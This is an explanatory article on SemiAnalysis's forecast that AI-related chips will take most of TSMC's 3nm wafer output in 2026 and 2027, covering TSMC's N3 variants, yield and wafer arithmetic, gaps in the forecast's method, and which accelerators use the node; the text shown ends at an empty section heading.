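# SemiAnalysis's forecast that AI chips will take most of TSMC's 3nm capacity

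## TSMC's 3nm process and who used it before 2026

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI-related chips would take just under 60% of the wafers from TSMC's 3nm process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected phone and PC processors to lose that capacity. Their 2027 figure was still untested in December 2026.

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm design processors, and TSMC manufactures them in its factories, called fabs. TSMC sells no processors of its own. It made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report. When customers want more wafers than the fabs can process, TSMC gives each one a share of its capacity, called an allocation.

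SemiAnalysis's own "AI-related" category includes accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It also includes the general-purpose processors that direct the accelerators (host CPUs) and the networking chips that link them.

### From wafer to packaged chip

Chips are made on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. A "wafer start" is one wafer entering the production line. Machines deposit, pattern and etch one layer after another until the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits. A recent process takes about a thousand steps, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). The manufacturer then tests the wafer and cuts it into pieces called dies. The share of dies that work is the yield.

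A phone processor is usually a single die, while a large AI chip combines several and needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside the accelerator so that data reaches it quickly enough. CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) is TSMC's packaging method for joining accelerator dies and HBM stacks in one unit. Apple's phone chips go through a different packaging process, which puts the memory on top of the processor. Apple and Nvidia were therefore not competing for the same packaging lines at the start of 2026, as *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out, but they were about to compete for the same wafers.

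A wafer takes months to become a chip on sale. In 2022 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that 3nm production would start in the second half of the year but would not bring in revenue until the first quarter of 2023, in remarks SemiAnalysis quoted at the time. He described a similar gap for the next process, 2nm, in TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), saying that production would start in the last quarter of 2025 and meaningful revenue around the end of the first quarter of 2026. A wafer that enters a fab late in 2026 therefore becomes a chip on sale in 2027, so AI's share of one year's wafers may differ from its share of the chips that reach customers that year.

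### Why capacity comes in wafers, and why it belongs to a node

The industry counts capacity in wafers per month because dies differ so much in size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that the basic M-series processors in Apple's Macs measure 150 to 170 mm², so roughly 400 fit on one wafer. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 858 mm², and at most 80 or so of those fit, fewer once the wafer's curved edge is taken into account. A fab's chip output therefore depends heavily on whose designs it is running, while the number of wafers it can process changes slowly. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) puts 3nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. Utilization is the number of wafers actually processed as a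 share of rated capacity.

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, with its own sequence of steps and its own rules for circuit layout. N5 is TSMC's 5nm family, which includes its 4nm variants. N3, the 3nm family, came next, followed by N2, the 2nm family. These numbers are labels and don't correspond to any dimension on the chip. For example, WikiChip Fuse reports that neighbouring transistor gates are 45 nm apart on the first version of N3.

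A customer with a finished N5 design cannot send it straight to an N3 line, because engineers have to rework the layout for N3's design rules and test it again. TSMC can reuse some equipment across nodes. In April 2024 Wei said the company could convert 5nm tools to 3nm work because the two sets of fabs are adjacent and connected, but that not every node allows this and TSMC had no firm plan to convert 7nm lines to 5nm. At Fab 18 in Tainan, phases 1 to 3 make N5 and phases 4 to 6 make N3, according to *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022). TSMC expected the conversion to lower its gross margin by one to two percentage points in the second half of 2024.

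In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was still converting 5nm tools to 3nm and was also letting its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines support one another. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that the conversions were still under way in October. The total that SemiAnalysis divides between AI and everything else is therefore not quite fixed. But every converted tool reduces capacity in the 5nm family, which produced most AI accelerators until 2026, so the gain in 3nm wafers overstates the gain for AI as a whole. TSMC can also build new fabs, but Wei said each takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. TSMC had not normally added capacity to a node once it reached its planned size. Over a year or two, then, one customer's extra 3nm wafers come largely out of another customer's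 allocation.

### N3B, N3E and N3P

TSMC started volume production on its first 3nm process, now usually called N3B, in the last quarter of 2022. N3B was expensive to run, mainly because of lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns with light. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which requires very expensive machines, and some N3B layers were so fine that they needed two EUV exposures each. Patel and Ahmad put N3B at about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number for N5. WikiChip Fuse, which has no connection to SemiAnalysis, also estimated 25 and calculated an increase of nearly 80%. Extra exposures add machine time per wafer and delay finished chips.

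Customers got little improvement for the extra cost. TSMC originally promised that SRAM, the fast memory that fills much of a modern processor, would be 20% denser than on N5, but the memory cell it presented in December 2022 was only about 5% denser.

Sources disagree about N3B's yield. Patel and Ahmad called it poor, but *TSMC's 3nm Journey* (Shilov, 2023) quotes Wei as saying in January 2023 that N3 had entered production "with good yield". TSMC does not publish yields by node, so outsiders could not settle the matter directly, but its later conduct fits Patel and Ahmad's account better. In April 2024 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that N3 would need 10 to 12 quarters to reach the company's average gross margin, compared with 8 to 10 for N5 and N7. He attributed the longer wait to the complexity of the process, a higher company average to catch up with, and prices that TSMC had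 set years ahead, before its costs rose, not to yield.

TSMC addressed these problems with N3E, which relaxed the finest dimensions and replaced double EUV exposures with single ones on the critical layers, cutting the estimated EUV count from 25 to 19. N3E also returned to an SRAM cell the same size as N5's, giving up N3B's 5% reduction. It is a separate process with different design rules, so companies with N3B designs had to redo their circuit blocks to use it. N3E entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2023, with about as many defects for a given area as N5 had at the same stage in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's third generation 3nm node on track* (2024).

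N3E was cheaper than N3B but still expensive. Patel and Ahmad estimated in 2022 that an N3E wafer would cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer and hold up to 56% more transistors in the same area. At best, the cost of each transistor would fall by about 13% (1.35 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 0.87). Most designs would gain closer to 30% in density, making each transistor slightly more expensive (1.35 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.04). The fixed cost of designing a chip for the newest process had also grown so large that Patel and Ahmad expected many companies to stay on N5 for a long time. Lower power use was a stronger reason to move. According to figures that Shilov collected, TSMC advertised that N3E would use 34% less power than N5 at the same speed.

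N3P followed in the second half of 2024. It is a slight optical shrink of N3E, with about 4% more density and 5% more speed, and it keeps N3E's design rules, so designers can reuse their N3E work. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* predicted that it would be among the most popular versions for that reason. TSMC has since added N3X, a version tuned for high-performance processors that entered production in 2025, and N3C, a simplified version planned for 2026. SemiAnalysis uses "N3 capacity" to mean the whole family, although a design for one version can't always be manufactured on another.

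### Phones and PCs came first

Apple made the early ramp possible. It used N3 variants for the A17 to A19 processors in iPhones and the M3 to M5 in Macs. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple filled more than 70% of 3nm capacity in the early period, and that TSMC knew Apple's orders three years ahead, which made it much less risky to pay for the fabs. Other customers followed once N3E arrived. Chiam and colleagues list Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and MediaTek's Dimensity phone processors, some MediaTek car and PC chips, and Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors.

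Die size helps explain why AI accelerators were slower to move to 3nm. In the simplest model of yield, defects land on the wafer at random and a single one ruins a die, so the yield is Y = e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Kundojjala and colleagues put TSMC's N3 yield above 80% for a 150 mm² die. At a yield of exactly 80%, the same defect density would leave only about 30% of 800 mm² dies working (0.8 raised to the power 800/150). Real accelerators do better because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Still, the yield lost on a new process rises steeply with die size, so makers of very large dies have good reason to let phone companies use it first.

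In April 2024 an analyst suggested to Wei that most AI accelerators were still on 5nm, a generation behind phones. Wei agreed that most were on 5nm or 4nm, and said TSMC's customers were already working on the next node and the one after because power consumption in data centers had become so important. In January 2026 Kundojjala and colleagues still described accelerators as largely one node behind.

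TSMC's sales by node fit this history. The company reports each node's share of wafer revenue every quarter, and comparing third quarters removes most of the seasonal swing from phone launches. The third-quarter shares below come from TSMC (2023), TSMC (2024) and TSMC (2025).

| Quarter | 3nm share of wafer revenue | 5nm share of wafer revenue | TSMC's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 6% | 37% | $17.28 billion |
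| Q3 2024 | 20% | 32% | $23.50 billion |
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 37% | $33.10 billion |

The shares understate the growth in sales because total revenue was growing too. If wafer revenue rose in line with total revenue, 3nm sales grew about sevenfold in two years. On the same assumption, 5nm sales nearly doubled while their share stayed roughly flat, at an age when a node would normally be losing business to its successor. Demand for accelerators is the most likely reason.

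These figures are shares of wafer revenue. A 3nm wafer sells for more than a 5nm one, so N3's share of the wafers themselves was smaller. The figures also don't show who bought the wafers. TSMC separately divides its sales by use, but its high-performance computing (HPC) category combines AI chips with many other processors, including the ones Apple designs for Macs and tablets. HPC reached 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but AI's share of 3nm can't be worked out from that figure.

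A few accelerators had moved to 3nm by then. Chiam and colleagues name AMD's MI350X and Google's seventh-generation TPU, which was in production during 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still used a 4nm variant of N5, and the company moved to 3nm with its next generation, Rubin, in 2026.

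## What SemiAnalysis projected and how it reached its figures

On 12 March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that they expected AI chips to take most of TSMC's N3 capacity. The main reason they gave was Nvidia's move from Blackwell to Rubin. Google, Amazon, AMD and Meta were also moving accelerators to N3, so most of the industry's AI chips would need N3 wafers within about a year.

SemiAnalysis projected that AI-related chips would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026, with the rest going mainly to phone and PC processors. It expected AI's share to reach 86% in 2027, even though TSMC was adding N3 capacity. It also projected that TSMC would run N3 at more than 100% utilization in the second half of 2026. TSMC would be unable to meet demand for two years, it forecast, because it lacked cleanroom space, the filtered factory floor where the machines stand.

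The 60% figure was also a forecast, since most of the year's wafers had not entered a fab by March. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips in 2026, so much of its business would not count toward N3 until 2027. This helps explain the large jump they forecast from 2026 to 2027.

### What the 86% counts

Press accounts tended to shorten the claim. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* opened by stating that 86% of N3 capacity could go to AI accelerators. Chiam and colleagues also counted host CPUs and networking chips in the 86%, such as Nvidia's Vera processor and the switches that connect its GPUs. The accelerators' share must therefore be below 86%, but SemiAnalysis has not published the split.

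It is also unclear which chips count as AI chips. Amazon's Graviton, a general-purpose processor made on 3nm, can direct Trainium accelerators as a host CPU or run an ordinary web server, which has little to do with AI. Chiam and colleagues don't explain how they classify such chips, and a broader definition would raise AI's share even if TSMC made exactly the same chips.

The word "capacity" is also inaccurate, because the 86% is a share of projected wafer output. SemiAnalysis estimates both the AI wafers and the total, and TSMC publishes neither. The Decoder also wrote that AI-related wafers "currently account for" just under 60% of N3 output, which makes a full-year forecast sound like a measurement.

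Output also lags behind wafer starts. SemiAnalysis wrote in an early article on N3 that an N5 wafer spends about three months in the fab and an N3 wafer much longer. Some wafers counted in 2027 output had therefore entered production by December 2026.

### Three ways to reach 86%

You can't tell from AI's rising share alone why it rose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that TSMC makes 100 N3 wafers in the first year, 60 for AI and 40 for everything else. AI's share can then reach 86% because TSMC makes more wafers for AI, fewer for everything else, or both.

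| Second year | AI wafers | Other wafers | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI orders grow, other orders hold steady | 246 | 40 | 286 | 86% |
| Phone chips leave for 2nm, AI orders hold steady | 60 | 10 | 70 | 86% |
| Both happen, total output flat | 86 | 14 | 100 | 86% |
| Both happen, total output up 20% | 103 | 17 | 120 | 86% |

The first case would require TSMC to nearly triple its N3 output in a year, far beyond any expansion under way. So if the forecast is right, the number of N3 wafers for phones and PCs must fall sharply. In the second case, AI's share rises 26 percentage points even though it gets no additional wafers. The last two rows are closer to what Chiam and colleagues described, with AI orders growing while phone chips move off N3.

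SemiAnalysis attributed part of the shift to phone makers' existing plans to move to N2 and said the shortage was hastening those moves, but it did not estimate how much each contributed. The difference matters to phone companies. If Apple had always planned to put its 2027 processors on N2, AI companies are taking over lines that Apple no longer needs. If Apple would have kept some products on N3, AI's projected 86% share includes wafers that Apple wanted.

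Most of the migration was probably planned. In January 2026 Kundojjala and colleagues already expected Apple to take 48% of N2. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, recorded the week of the N3 forecast, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that 2nm designs take more than a year. A phone company that first noticed the shortage in early 2026 would have struggled to get a new N2 processor on sale before the second half of 2027. It could more easily have delayed a product or kept selling an old one.

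### How utilization can pass 100%

A factory's rated capacity is an estimate of how much it can process under normal conditions, assuming a certain amount of maintenance, mix of products and number of steps per wafer. TSMC can exceed its rated capacity by changing any of these, for example by postponing maintenance.

Chiam and colleagues pointed in particular to the method of sending some process layers to other fabs. For example, the slowest group of machines in an N3 fab might be able to perform 2 million passes a month. If each wafer needs 20 passes through that group, the fab can process 100,000 wafers a month. If a neighboring fab takes over one of those passes, the first fab's machines have only 19 to do on each wafer and can handle about 105,000 wafers, or 105% of the fab's rated capacity. This works only if the first fab's other machines have spare capacity, and it uses some of the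 neighboring fab's capacity. Wei's remark that TSMC's 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines support one another is consistent with this account.

Utilization above 100% is different from demand above 100%. If customers ordered 130 wafers for every 100 that TSMC can make, utilization would still be limited by how many the fabs could process. The amount of unmet demand also depends on price, because some customers would drop out if TSMC charged enough.

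By September 2026, the shortage had lasted through the first six months of the two-year forecast. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported from supply-chain sources that 3nm capacity was still scarce and that Amazon had recently obtained more of it. The same sources named Nvidia and Apple as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. This supports the claim of a shortage, but Chen gives no utilization figure, and Apple was clearly still a major TSMC customer.

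### From chip forecasts to wafers

Chiam and colleagues credit their N3 charts to two databases that SemiAnalysis sells. The *Accelerator & HBM Model* tracks more than 85 accelerator products and estimates how many wafers each uses per quarter and on which node. The *Foundry Industry Model* estimates how many wafers TSMC and other foundries can make. Neither comes with a newsletter subscription, so even paying readers can't check the calculation.

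The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar model openly, which makes the general method easier to see. Epoch starts with the number of chips of each type a company produced and adjusts for manufacturing delays and inventory. It converts the adjusted counts into wafers using die sizes and yields, then compares the result with its estimate of total supply.

To see how accelerator shipments convert into wafers, suppose a hypothetical company plans to ship 5 million accelerators with two large dies each, so it needs 10 million working dies. If 60 dies fit on a wafer and 70% of them are usable, each wafer supplies 42, and the company needs about 238,000 wafers. If the yield is 60% instead, each wafer supplies 36 and the company needs about 278,000, so a ten-point error in yield changes the wafer estimate by 17%.

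Epoch AI warns that its chip counts are least certain when a company is selling two generations at once, because companies report revenue for whole divisions and outsiders have to guess the mix. Nvidia was selling two generations in 2026. The problem is worse for a forecast of one node, since each Blackwell chip miscounted as a Rubin chip shifts forecast wafer demand from N5 to N3.

SemiAnalysis tries to limit such errors by counting each product twice. One count uses wafer orders, packaging bookings and memory makers' production plans to estimate how many units suppliers could make. The other is an independent count of shipments. Analysts then reconcile the two, and a gap may indicate a component shortage. This is a sensible check for past quarters, but there were no 2027 shipments to track, so both counts for that year rested on forecasts.

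On the supply side, SemiAnalysis estimates how many wafers each machine can process and follows TSMC's plans for new fabs. Patel gave a rough calculation of this kind in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He assumed that an EUV lithography machine makes 75 wafer passes an hour and runs 90% of the time, and that a 3nm wafer needs 20 EUV passes. One machine could then support about 2,500 wafers a month (75 × 0.9 × 730 hours ÷ 20).

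A member of SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, objected to the throughput figure. The member noted that ASML, which makes the machines, advertises 165 to 220 wafers an hour for recent models. Those speeds assume a particular dose of light, and the member wondered whether TSMC uses a higher dose, which would slow the machines down, but nobody in the discussion settled the question.

Patel's throughput figure also looks old. In the early N3 article, SemiAnalysis estimated that ten EUV machines could support about 15,000 N3 wafers a month if each wafer needed 30 to 35 exposures. That is 62 to 72 exposures an hour per machine, almost the same as Patel's 67.5 after downtime. Yet Patel said in the interview that ASML had improved throughput rapidly and that he was ignoring the gains for simplicity. If the paid model also ignores them, it would understate how many wafers TSMC can make. But Patel was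 estimating the world's AI capacity in 2030, and the paid model may well use better figures.

When customers want more wafers than TSMC can make, estimating AI's share requires predicting who will get them, as well as forecasting chip demand and capacity. Chiam and colleagues assumed that TSMC would give AI companies priority because their chips bring in more money, they account for most of TSMC's growth, and they commit to purchases years ahead. The 86% figure depends heavily on this assumption. If TSMC gave its phone customers priority instead, AI's share could be much lower even if AI demand were just as strong.

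Patel himself described TSMC as more cautious, saying it preferred to give wafers to server CPUs such as Graviton before accelerators such as Trainium because it saw CPU sales as steadier. He said Nvidia got its large allocation mostly because it had placed firm orders earlier than Google or Amazon.

### What SemiAnalysis leaves out

Chiam and colleagues chart N3 capacity and shipments, but their text gives no quarterly capacity figures and no wafer total for either year. It also omits each chip's yield, the number of dies per wafer and any error range. Readers therefore can't tell whether 86% means between 83% and 89% or just probably more than two-thirds.

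Some of the missing numbers can be estimated from others in the article. SemiAnalysis projected that phone chips would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Phones can't use more than the roughly 40% left after AI, so SemiAnalysis must have expected TSMC to make more than a million N3 wafers that year. Its scenarios for reassigning phone wafers also imply a little over six Rubin GPUs per wafer (700,000 GPUs from about 109,000 wafers). That is low, even allowing for several dies per GPU and heavy yield losses, because a wafer holds roughly 60 of the largest possible dies. The most likely explanation is that SemiAnalysis also counts the wafers needed for each GPU's share of the Vera CPUs and networking chips, but it doesn't say so in the article.

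The two databases also have uneven coverage. SemiAnalysis advertises detailed wafer models for Apple, Intel and Huawei, but lists those for Qualcomm and MediaTek, two of the main phone-chip customers on N3, as still to come. It has a general model for smartphones and tablets, and the ones for PCs and servers are also planned. Its estimates for Apple and for accelerators are therefore probably more reliable than those for Android phones or host CPUs.

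### SemiAnalysis's business and forecasting record

SemiAnalysis began as Patel's newsletter and now earns most of its revenue by selling research and data to investors and technology companies, including Nvidia. Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor* reports that the company has more than 250,000 subscribers, most of whom pay nothing, and that it expected revenue above $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. When the interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Patel how much computing power Google would have by the end of 2027, he replied, "Buy my data." He also said on the podcast that about 60% of the business came from industry and 40% from hedge funds.

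The N3 article is partly an advertisement. Forecasting a dramatic shortage attracts customers, and some of them own shares in companies that would benefit from one. But customers who trade on the numbers or plan production around them will notice if the numbers are wrong, and they have access to details the public lacks.

SemiAnalysis has a decent record on supply forecasts, as far as outsiders can judge. In 2021 it reported that N3 wafer shipments would be delayed, and N3 did not bring in revenue until 2023. In 2022 its analysts predicted that many companies would stay on N5 for a long time, and TSMC still earned more from N5 than from N3 in the third quarter of 2025.

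Patel says clients constantly tell him his numbers are too high and later find that his numbers were right. He didn't list past forecasts that would let anyone check this. SemiAnalysis says it tests every forecast against reported results before its next quarterly release, but its product description doesn't give the size of the errors.

Other forecasters' mistakes suggest how large those errors can be. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* describes an earlier forecast of the whole AI-chip market in 2027 that was much too low. Nvidia alone later took in 60% of the forecast amount in a single quarter. Underestimating AI demand does not necessarily support SemiAnalysis's projection, because once a node is full, extra demand raises AI's share only if TSMC takes wafers away from other customers.

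In the SemiWiki discussion, one member pointed out that the N3 charts showed capacity falling each quarter from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 while wafer shipments rose. Both could be true if TSMC had idle N3 lines at the start of the period and filled them as it converted others, or if wafers started earlier were still being processed. But a decline in N3 capacity is odd when TSMC was converting N5 tools to N3, and no one from SemiAnalysis explained it in the discussion.

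Others in the discussion questioned the firm's expertise. One said that Patel's work had improved since he hired specialists in chip design and AI, but that he had yet to earn credibility on manufacturing. Another, speaking for SemiWiki, recalled that Patel had reacted defensively when the site's experts corrected his early articles, and that their collaboration had ended after a dispute. SemiWiki competes with SemiAnalysis for readers, so this account isn't neutral.

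A more serious problem is that the 86% figure seems to conflict with a forecast SemiAnalysis had published two months earlier. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues used the same foundry model to predict that Nvidia would use more N3 wafers than Apple "by 4Q27". If they meant that Nvidia would overtake Apple around the end of 2027, Apple would be the larger N3 customer for most of that year. But if AI takes 86% of output, Apple can have at most 14%. Nvidia would have less than that for most of the year, so Google, Amazon, AMD and the rest would have to use more than 70% of N3 between them. That is hard to believe when Nvidia's Rubin is supposed to be the main source of demand.

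The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast recalled a very different figure from SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia would take about 70% of N3 by 2027, and Patel did not dispute it. Either SemiAnalysis sharply raised its forecast for Nvidia between January and March, or the January sentence was loosely worded and meant only that Nvidia would pass Apple sometime before the end of 2027. The March article doesn't mention the earlier forecast. A revision that large in two months would be a reason to expect more before the end of 2027.

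SemiAnalysis does not appear to have publicly revised its headline figures. It repeated "roughly 60%" for 2026 and "about 86%" for 2027 in a later thread on X, which PulseAugur reproduces in *AI hardware bottleneck shifts to memory, consuming most advanced wafers*. The figures in its paid models may have changed since. According to The Information's profile of Patel, SemiAnalysis published a pessimistic note about Rubin several days after Nvidia's March conference, within weeks of the N3 forecast. A delay to Rubin would lower AI's share of N3 in 2026 and could push some of those wafers into 2027.

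## Product records: which AI chips are made on 3nm

AI chips can take most of TSMC's 3nm (N3) capacity only if the main accelerators use it. Chiam and colleagues wrote that "all the main AI accelerator families" were moving to N3 in 2026. That is right about Nvidia and Amazon, but Google and AMD already had chips on N3 in 2025, and AMD planned to put its next compute dies on N2.

### Nvidia

SemiAnalysis named Nvidia's Rubin as the main source of new N3 demand, so its forecast depends most on Nvidia's schedule. The previous generation, Blackwell, stayed on 4NP, one of TSMC's 4nm processes, even in the upgraded B300 version, according to an earlier SemiAnalysis article.

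A Rubin GPU has two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure (the reticle limit). HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) lists each at around 800 mm². Smaller dies, called chiplets, handle the connections to other chips, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball's *Vera Rubin* (2026). In a technical article in July 2026, Nvidia confirmed the two reticle-limited dies and a total of 336 billion transistors, but it did not name the manufacturing process. Chiam and colleagues identify the process as N3P, as did Notebookcheck while the first chips were still in testing at TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists it as 3nm.

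Rubin arrived roughly on time. Nvidia had planned volume production for the second half of 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*. In July Nvidia wrote that the Vera Rubin platform, which combines the GPUs with Vera CPUs, "is ramping into full production", and in November it announced that its Vera Rubin racks had shipped. The platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). On 1 December Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which 박 (2026) converts to 72,000 GPUs in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

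Nvidia's data-center revenue in the same quarter was $107.6 billion, so Vera Rubin accounted for about 19% of it. Most of the rest presumably came from Blackwell systems, which fits SemiAnalysis's forecast that Blackwell would outsell Rubin in 2026.

In late November the Japanese bank Nomura cut its estimate of the 2026 supply of Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips by 19%, to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). The previous figure was about 2.02 million. 杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, attributes the cut to shortages of memory and other components and to the pace of the product changeover. Nomura expected customers to receive some of the delayed orders in 2027.

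The cut probably affects 2026 wafer output much less than 2026 shipments. Epoch AI estimates that a foundry makes an accelerator's logic dies about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships. TSMC would therefore have made the dies for a mid-January delivery by about late September. If memory was the missing part, the finished dies would have gone into storage. N3 output would have fallen only if Nvidia had foreseen the shortage and ordered fewer wafers.

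Nvidia also changed its plans for Rubin CPX, an accelerator for the stage in which a model reads its prompt. Chu and colleagues reported in February that Nvidia had first planned to put the chip in the main Rubin rack but would probably sell it in separate racks. Nvidia later replaced the chip's GDDR7 memory with HBM4, and Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* gives early 2027 as the expected release date.

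In July there were rumours that a later rack, the Kyber NVL144, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, insisted that the roadmap was intact but did not address the rumours, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). A delay would reduce demand for N3 wafers in 2027 only if Nvidia couldn't sell as many GPUs in its existing racks.

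### Google

Google moved before Nvidia, going from 5nm with TPU v6 to N3E with TPU v7, also called Ironwood.

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training models and TPU 8i for running them. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* described them as "coming soon". Sources disagree about which manufacturing process they use. Chiam and colleagues had said in March that TPU v8 would stay on N3, and Tom's Hardware also places both chips in the N3 family. But The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives 2nm, and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives the same figure, qualified with "apparently".

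N3 seems more likely than 2nm. TSMC expected meaningful 2nm revenue only from around the end of March 2026, so a large 2nm accelerator on sale that year would be unusually early. The Next Web's memory details are also doubtful. It lists eight memory stacks for TPU 8t and six for TPU 8i, while heise online lists 216 GB for 8t and 288 GB for 8i. If each stack holds 36 GB, as Rubin's do, those capacities imply six stacks for 8t and eight for 8i.

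The disagreement matters for the 2027 forecast because SemiAnalysis expected Google's orders to grow quickly. If TPU 8 uses N2, much of that growth will be outside N3, and AI's share of N3 will be lower than projected unless other AI companies take the wafers.

Google expanded the TPU 8 line in November. Vahdat (2026) counted four new TPU systems in one year in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8i Max puts two chips in one package, so each package needs about twice as much accelerator silicon as an ordinary 8i.

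### Amazon, AMD and Meta

Amazon's Trainium2 used 5nm, and Trainium3 uses N3P. Chiam and colleagues expected Trainium3 wafers to start entering TSMC's fabs in early 2026 and output to rise sharply in the second half. Chen's September report that Amazon had obtained more 3nm capacity fits that schedule, but the extra capacity could also have been for Graviton CPUs.

AMD has usually adopted new processes early. Its MI400 series, the successor to the MI350X, will combine two nodes in one package, with compute dies (XCDs) on N2 and supporting dies (AIDs and MIDs) on N3. Each MI400 will therefore still add to N3 demand, and a shortage on either node could delay production.

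Meta's MTIA accelerators are also moving to N3, but Chiam and colleagues expected much lower volumes than for the other families.

The processes and forecasts in this table come from Chiam and colleagues, and the earlier Google and Amazon processes from Epoch AI.

| Chip family | TSMC process | Previous process | Start of production | What had shipped by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | N3P | 4NP (Blackwell) | Second half of 2026 | More than 1,000 racks a month by December |
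| Google TPU v7 | N3E | 5nm (TPU v6) | By 2025 | Generally available to cloud customers |
| Google TPU 8t and 8i | N3, or 2nm in some reports | N3E (TPU v7) | 2026, as forecast in March | Release planned for late 2026; no volume figure |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3P | 5nm (Trainium2) | Early 2026, as forecast in March | Large second-half increase forecast; no volume figure |
| AMD MI350X | N3 | 5nm family | By 2025 | On the market since 2025 |
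| AMD MI400 series | N2 compute dies, N3 supporting dies | N3 (MI350X) | Later than MI350X | No volume figure |
| Meta MTIA | N3 | 5nm family | 2026, as forecast in March | Low volume forecast; no volume figure |

The phrase "in 2026" is therefore more accurate for when most of the demand arrives than for when each company moved to N3. Nvidia is by far the largest seller, so N3 orders would have jumped when it switched nodes, regardless of what its competitors did the year before.

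TechNews' *AI 晶片應用擴大，台積電 3 奈米版圖再延伸* (2026) lists Tesla's AI5 among the chips driving demand for TSMC's 3nm process, with volume production due in mid-2027, first for the company's humanoid robots. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is also having Samsung make AI5, so TSMC will get only part of the order. It's unclear whether SemiAnalysis would count a robot's processor as AI-related.

### CPUs and networking chips

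SemiAnalysis's 86% also includes the chips that surround the accelerators. Nvidia's main Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and 36 NVLink 6 switches, which connect the GPUs to one another. The NVLink 6 switch is a single die, while Vera has six. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that Nvidia split Vera into several dies because it needed more silicon than fits within the reticle limit. The compute die alone is about as large as the limit allows. Chiam and colleagues say that all of Vera's silicon uses N3P.

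Nvidia also sells Vera in ordinary servers with no Rubin GPUs. Those processors use the same N3 wafers but may run software that has little to do with AI, so Vera, like Amazon's Graviton, is hard to classify as an AI or non-AI chip.

Other switches connect the racks to each other. Chiam and colleagues list two on N3, Nvidia's Spectrum-6 and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. Spectrum-6 has eight input/output chiplets around its main switch die. Chiam and colleagues also expected adoption of 3nm optical signal processors, small chips that clean up the signals sent over fiber-optic links, to begin with Rubin. Nvidia will sell one version of Spectrum-6 with the optical parts built into the package and another that takes plug-in modules, which is where these processors normally sit. Chu and colleagues expected the plug-in version to be more common.

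The BlueField-4 chip in a Rubin system, which handles networking and storage, is not made on N3. It reuses the die from Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU, which predates the company's move to 3nm. Many large cloud companies will replace BlueField-4 with their own hardware.

Google's N3 demand depends partly on which process each of its host CPUs uses, and these CPUs are harder to assign to a process. In its own servers, Google uses one of its Axion CPUs for every two TPU 8i chips, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). It previously used x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, and the 8tx uses AMD processors again.

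### Why the roadmaps converged

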